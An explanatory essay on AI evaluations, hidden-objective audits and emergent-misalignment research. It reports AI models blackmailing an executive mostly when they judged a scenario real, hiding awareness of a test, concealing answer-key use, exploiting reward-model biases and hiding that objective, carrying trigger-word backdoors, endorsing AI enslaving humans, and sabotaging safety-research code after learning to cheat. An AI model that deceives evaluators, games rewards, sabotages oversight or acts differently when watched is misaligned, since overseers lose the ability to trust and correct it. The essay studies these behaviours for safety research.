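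Recognizing a test matters if it changes how models behave. In one version of the blackmail experiment, Lynch and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 to first consider whether it was being tested. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of the runs where it concluded that it was being tested. This is only a correlation, since the runs may have differed in other ways.

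A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it, so reading its written reasoning is not enough to detect this. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's report on the model's abilities and risks, describes a linear probe for the concept of being in a test. The probe indicated that the model recognised the test between 8% and 17% of the time. The researchers then suppressed the concept in the model's activations, much as others had done with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model became modestly more willing to follow harmful instructions and assist with misuse, but deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little.

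These results are only partly reassuring, because nobody knows how much of the model's awareness the intervention removed. Evaluators can also write more realistic tests, but they may need to look inside the model again to find out whether a new test fools it. In another test in the system card, the model came across an answer key and gave the correct answer with low confidence. Anthropic had a second model describe the first one's activations in words, and the description included the idea that too much confidence would look suspicious. Such descriptions can be wrong, but an evaluator who saw only the answer would have had no reason to suspect anything.

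### Evaluations and the six features

1. An agreed object and vocabulary: partly. Evaluators can test the same model, but its score also depends on the tools and instructions they give it. They agree on what it means to complete a programming task, and much less on what counts as scheming.
2. Exemplars: yes. Researchers have extended the time horizon to new subjects and reused the blackmail scenario in later tests.
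3. Shared methods and tools: yes. Companies report scores on the same public benchmarks, and many evaluators use Inspect, free software from the UK AI Security Institute. On this feature evaluations look more standardised than interpretability.
4. Puzzles expected to have answers: yes for most capabilities. Whether a model would behave well in every situation it will ever meet may be impossible to settle by testing.
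5. Agreed standards for judging a result: partly. Evaluators usually agree on whether a model passed, but not on what passing implies.
6. Errors that other groups find and correct: yes. METR publishes its data, and outsiders with no connection to it have reanalysed them. METR also corrected a mistake of its own in March 2026, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

Capability tests have known answers, because someone wrote the task and can check the solution. But nobody has a list of a commercial model's true propensities to check a propensity test against. Researchers can get around this by deliberately giving a model a propensity themselves.

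### A model with a hidden objective

A model organism is a model that researchers have deliberately given a flaw so they can study it, as biologists study a mutation in fruit flies. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) used one to test whether investigators could find a flaw they knew nothing about.

The hidden objective was to get high scores from the reward model, a program that rates a language model's answers during training. The researchers invented 52 biases for the reward model, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They trained one of Anthropic's models on made-up documents about these biases, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. It also exploited the other five, which suggests that it had learned the general objective and not just 47 habits. Further training made it less likely to reveal any of this when asked.

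Four teams then had three days to work out what was wrong with the model. Three of them had its weights and training data, and all three succeeded, using sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and prompts designed to expose the problem. The fourth team could only talk to the model, as a customer would, and it failed.

The experiment shows that an audit can work, but not how much interpretability contributed, because the successful teams had the training data as well as the weights. It also involved only four teams. Other researchers have since recreated the model with Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, so anyone can try the audit. *AuditBench* (2026) extends the approach to 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, and uses an AI agent as the investigator. Interpretability tools sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only sent prompts to the model and collected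 its replies. Some tools that produced useful evidence on their own did not help the agent reach the right conclusion.

Artificial flaws may also be too easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after training on a narrow subject. The activations on the first few words of an unrelated text had shifted enough to reveal the subject. Mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of the trace. A method that succeeds on a crudely made model organism might therefore miss a flaw that developed during a company's normal training.

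### Emergent misalignment

Researchers sometimes create a flaw by accident. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and receives code with a security hole, with no warning about the hole. They then asked the model questions that had nothing to do with programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o never gave misaligned answers to these questions.

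The most informative control used the same insecure code, but the user requested it for a computer security class. That model stayed almost entirely normal, so the cause was apparently something about the deceptive context and not the code itself. In another version, the model wrote insecure code only when a trigger word appeared in the prompt. Its other misbehaviour also appeared only with the trigger, so an evaluator who didn't know the word would have missed it.

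Experts the team surveyed before publication had not expected the result, and other groups soon reproduced it. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about sport. These models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. Their answers were coherent 99% of the time, compared with 67% for an earlier open model trained on insecure code. The effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters.

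Reliable, easily produced examples made it easier to look for a cause. In a companion study, the same group found a direction in one misaligned model's activations. Removing it from other models, which had been trained on different bad advice, largely eliminated their misalignment too. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after training. One feature that had become more active also responded strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters. Increasing it in the original model produced misaligned answers, and reducing it in the misaligned model suppressed them. Further training on a few hundred examples of good behaviour was enough to realign the model.

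This suggests that the model had learned to act like a bad character, but it doesn't explain why the model learned that rather than just to give bad medical advice. Turner, Soligo and colleagues addressed this question in *Narrow Misalignment Is Hard, Emergent Misalignment Is Easy* (2025). They trained a model that misbehaved only on medical questions, but they had to penalise changes in its other answers. A model that misbehaved generally fitted the training data better for a given size of change to its weights and withstood random disturbance better, so training tends to find the general solution first.

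MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) observed a related effect in conditions closer to a company's real training. Their model learned to cheat on programming tasks, and then tried to sabotage code for safety research in 12% of test runs. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. Betley and colleagues' classroom control had already suggested this remedy.

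### How much of this needed interpretability

Work on emergent misalignment closely resembles normal science. It has an exemplar that anyone can repeat, controls that rule out simple explanations, and groups that build on each other's results. It began with an unexpected observation, as Kuhn thought discoveries usually do. Researchers still disagree about how to judge whether an answer is misaligned, and they often use another language model to judge, but the difference between 20% and zero doesn't depend much on borderline cases.

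Researchers needed only behavioural experiments, not interpretability, to establish that the effect existed, which training data caused it and how to reduce it. Betley and colleagues discovered it by training GPT-4o through OpenAI's commercial service, without seeing the weights or activations. Anthropic found its remedy by changing the instructions and measuring what the model did.

Interpretability contributed most to the explanation. Behavioural tests could show that models trained on insecure code and models trained on bad medical advice gave similar answers, but researchers had to change the activations to show that one direction contributed to the misbehaviour in both. They mostly used simple directions and comparisons between models, and did not trace a complete circuit.
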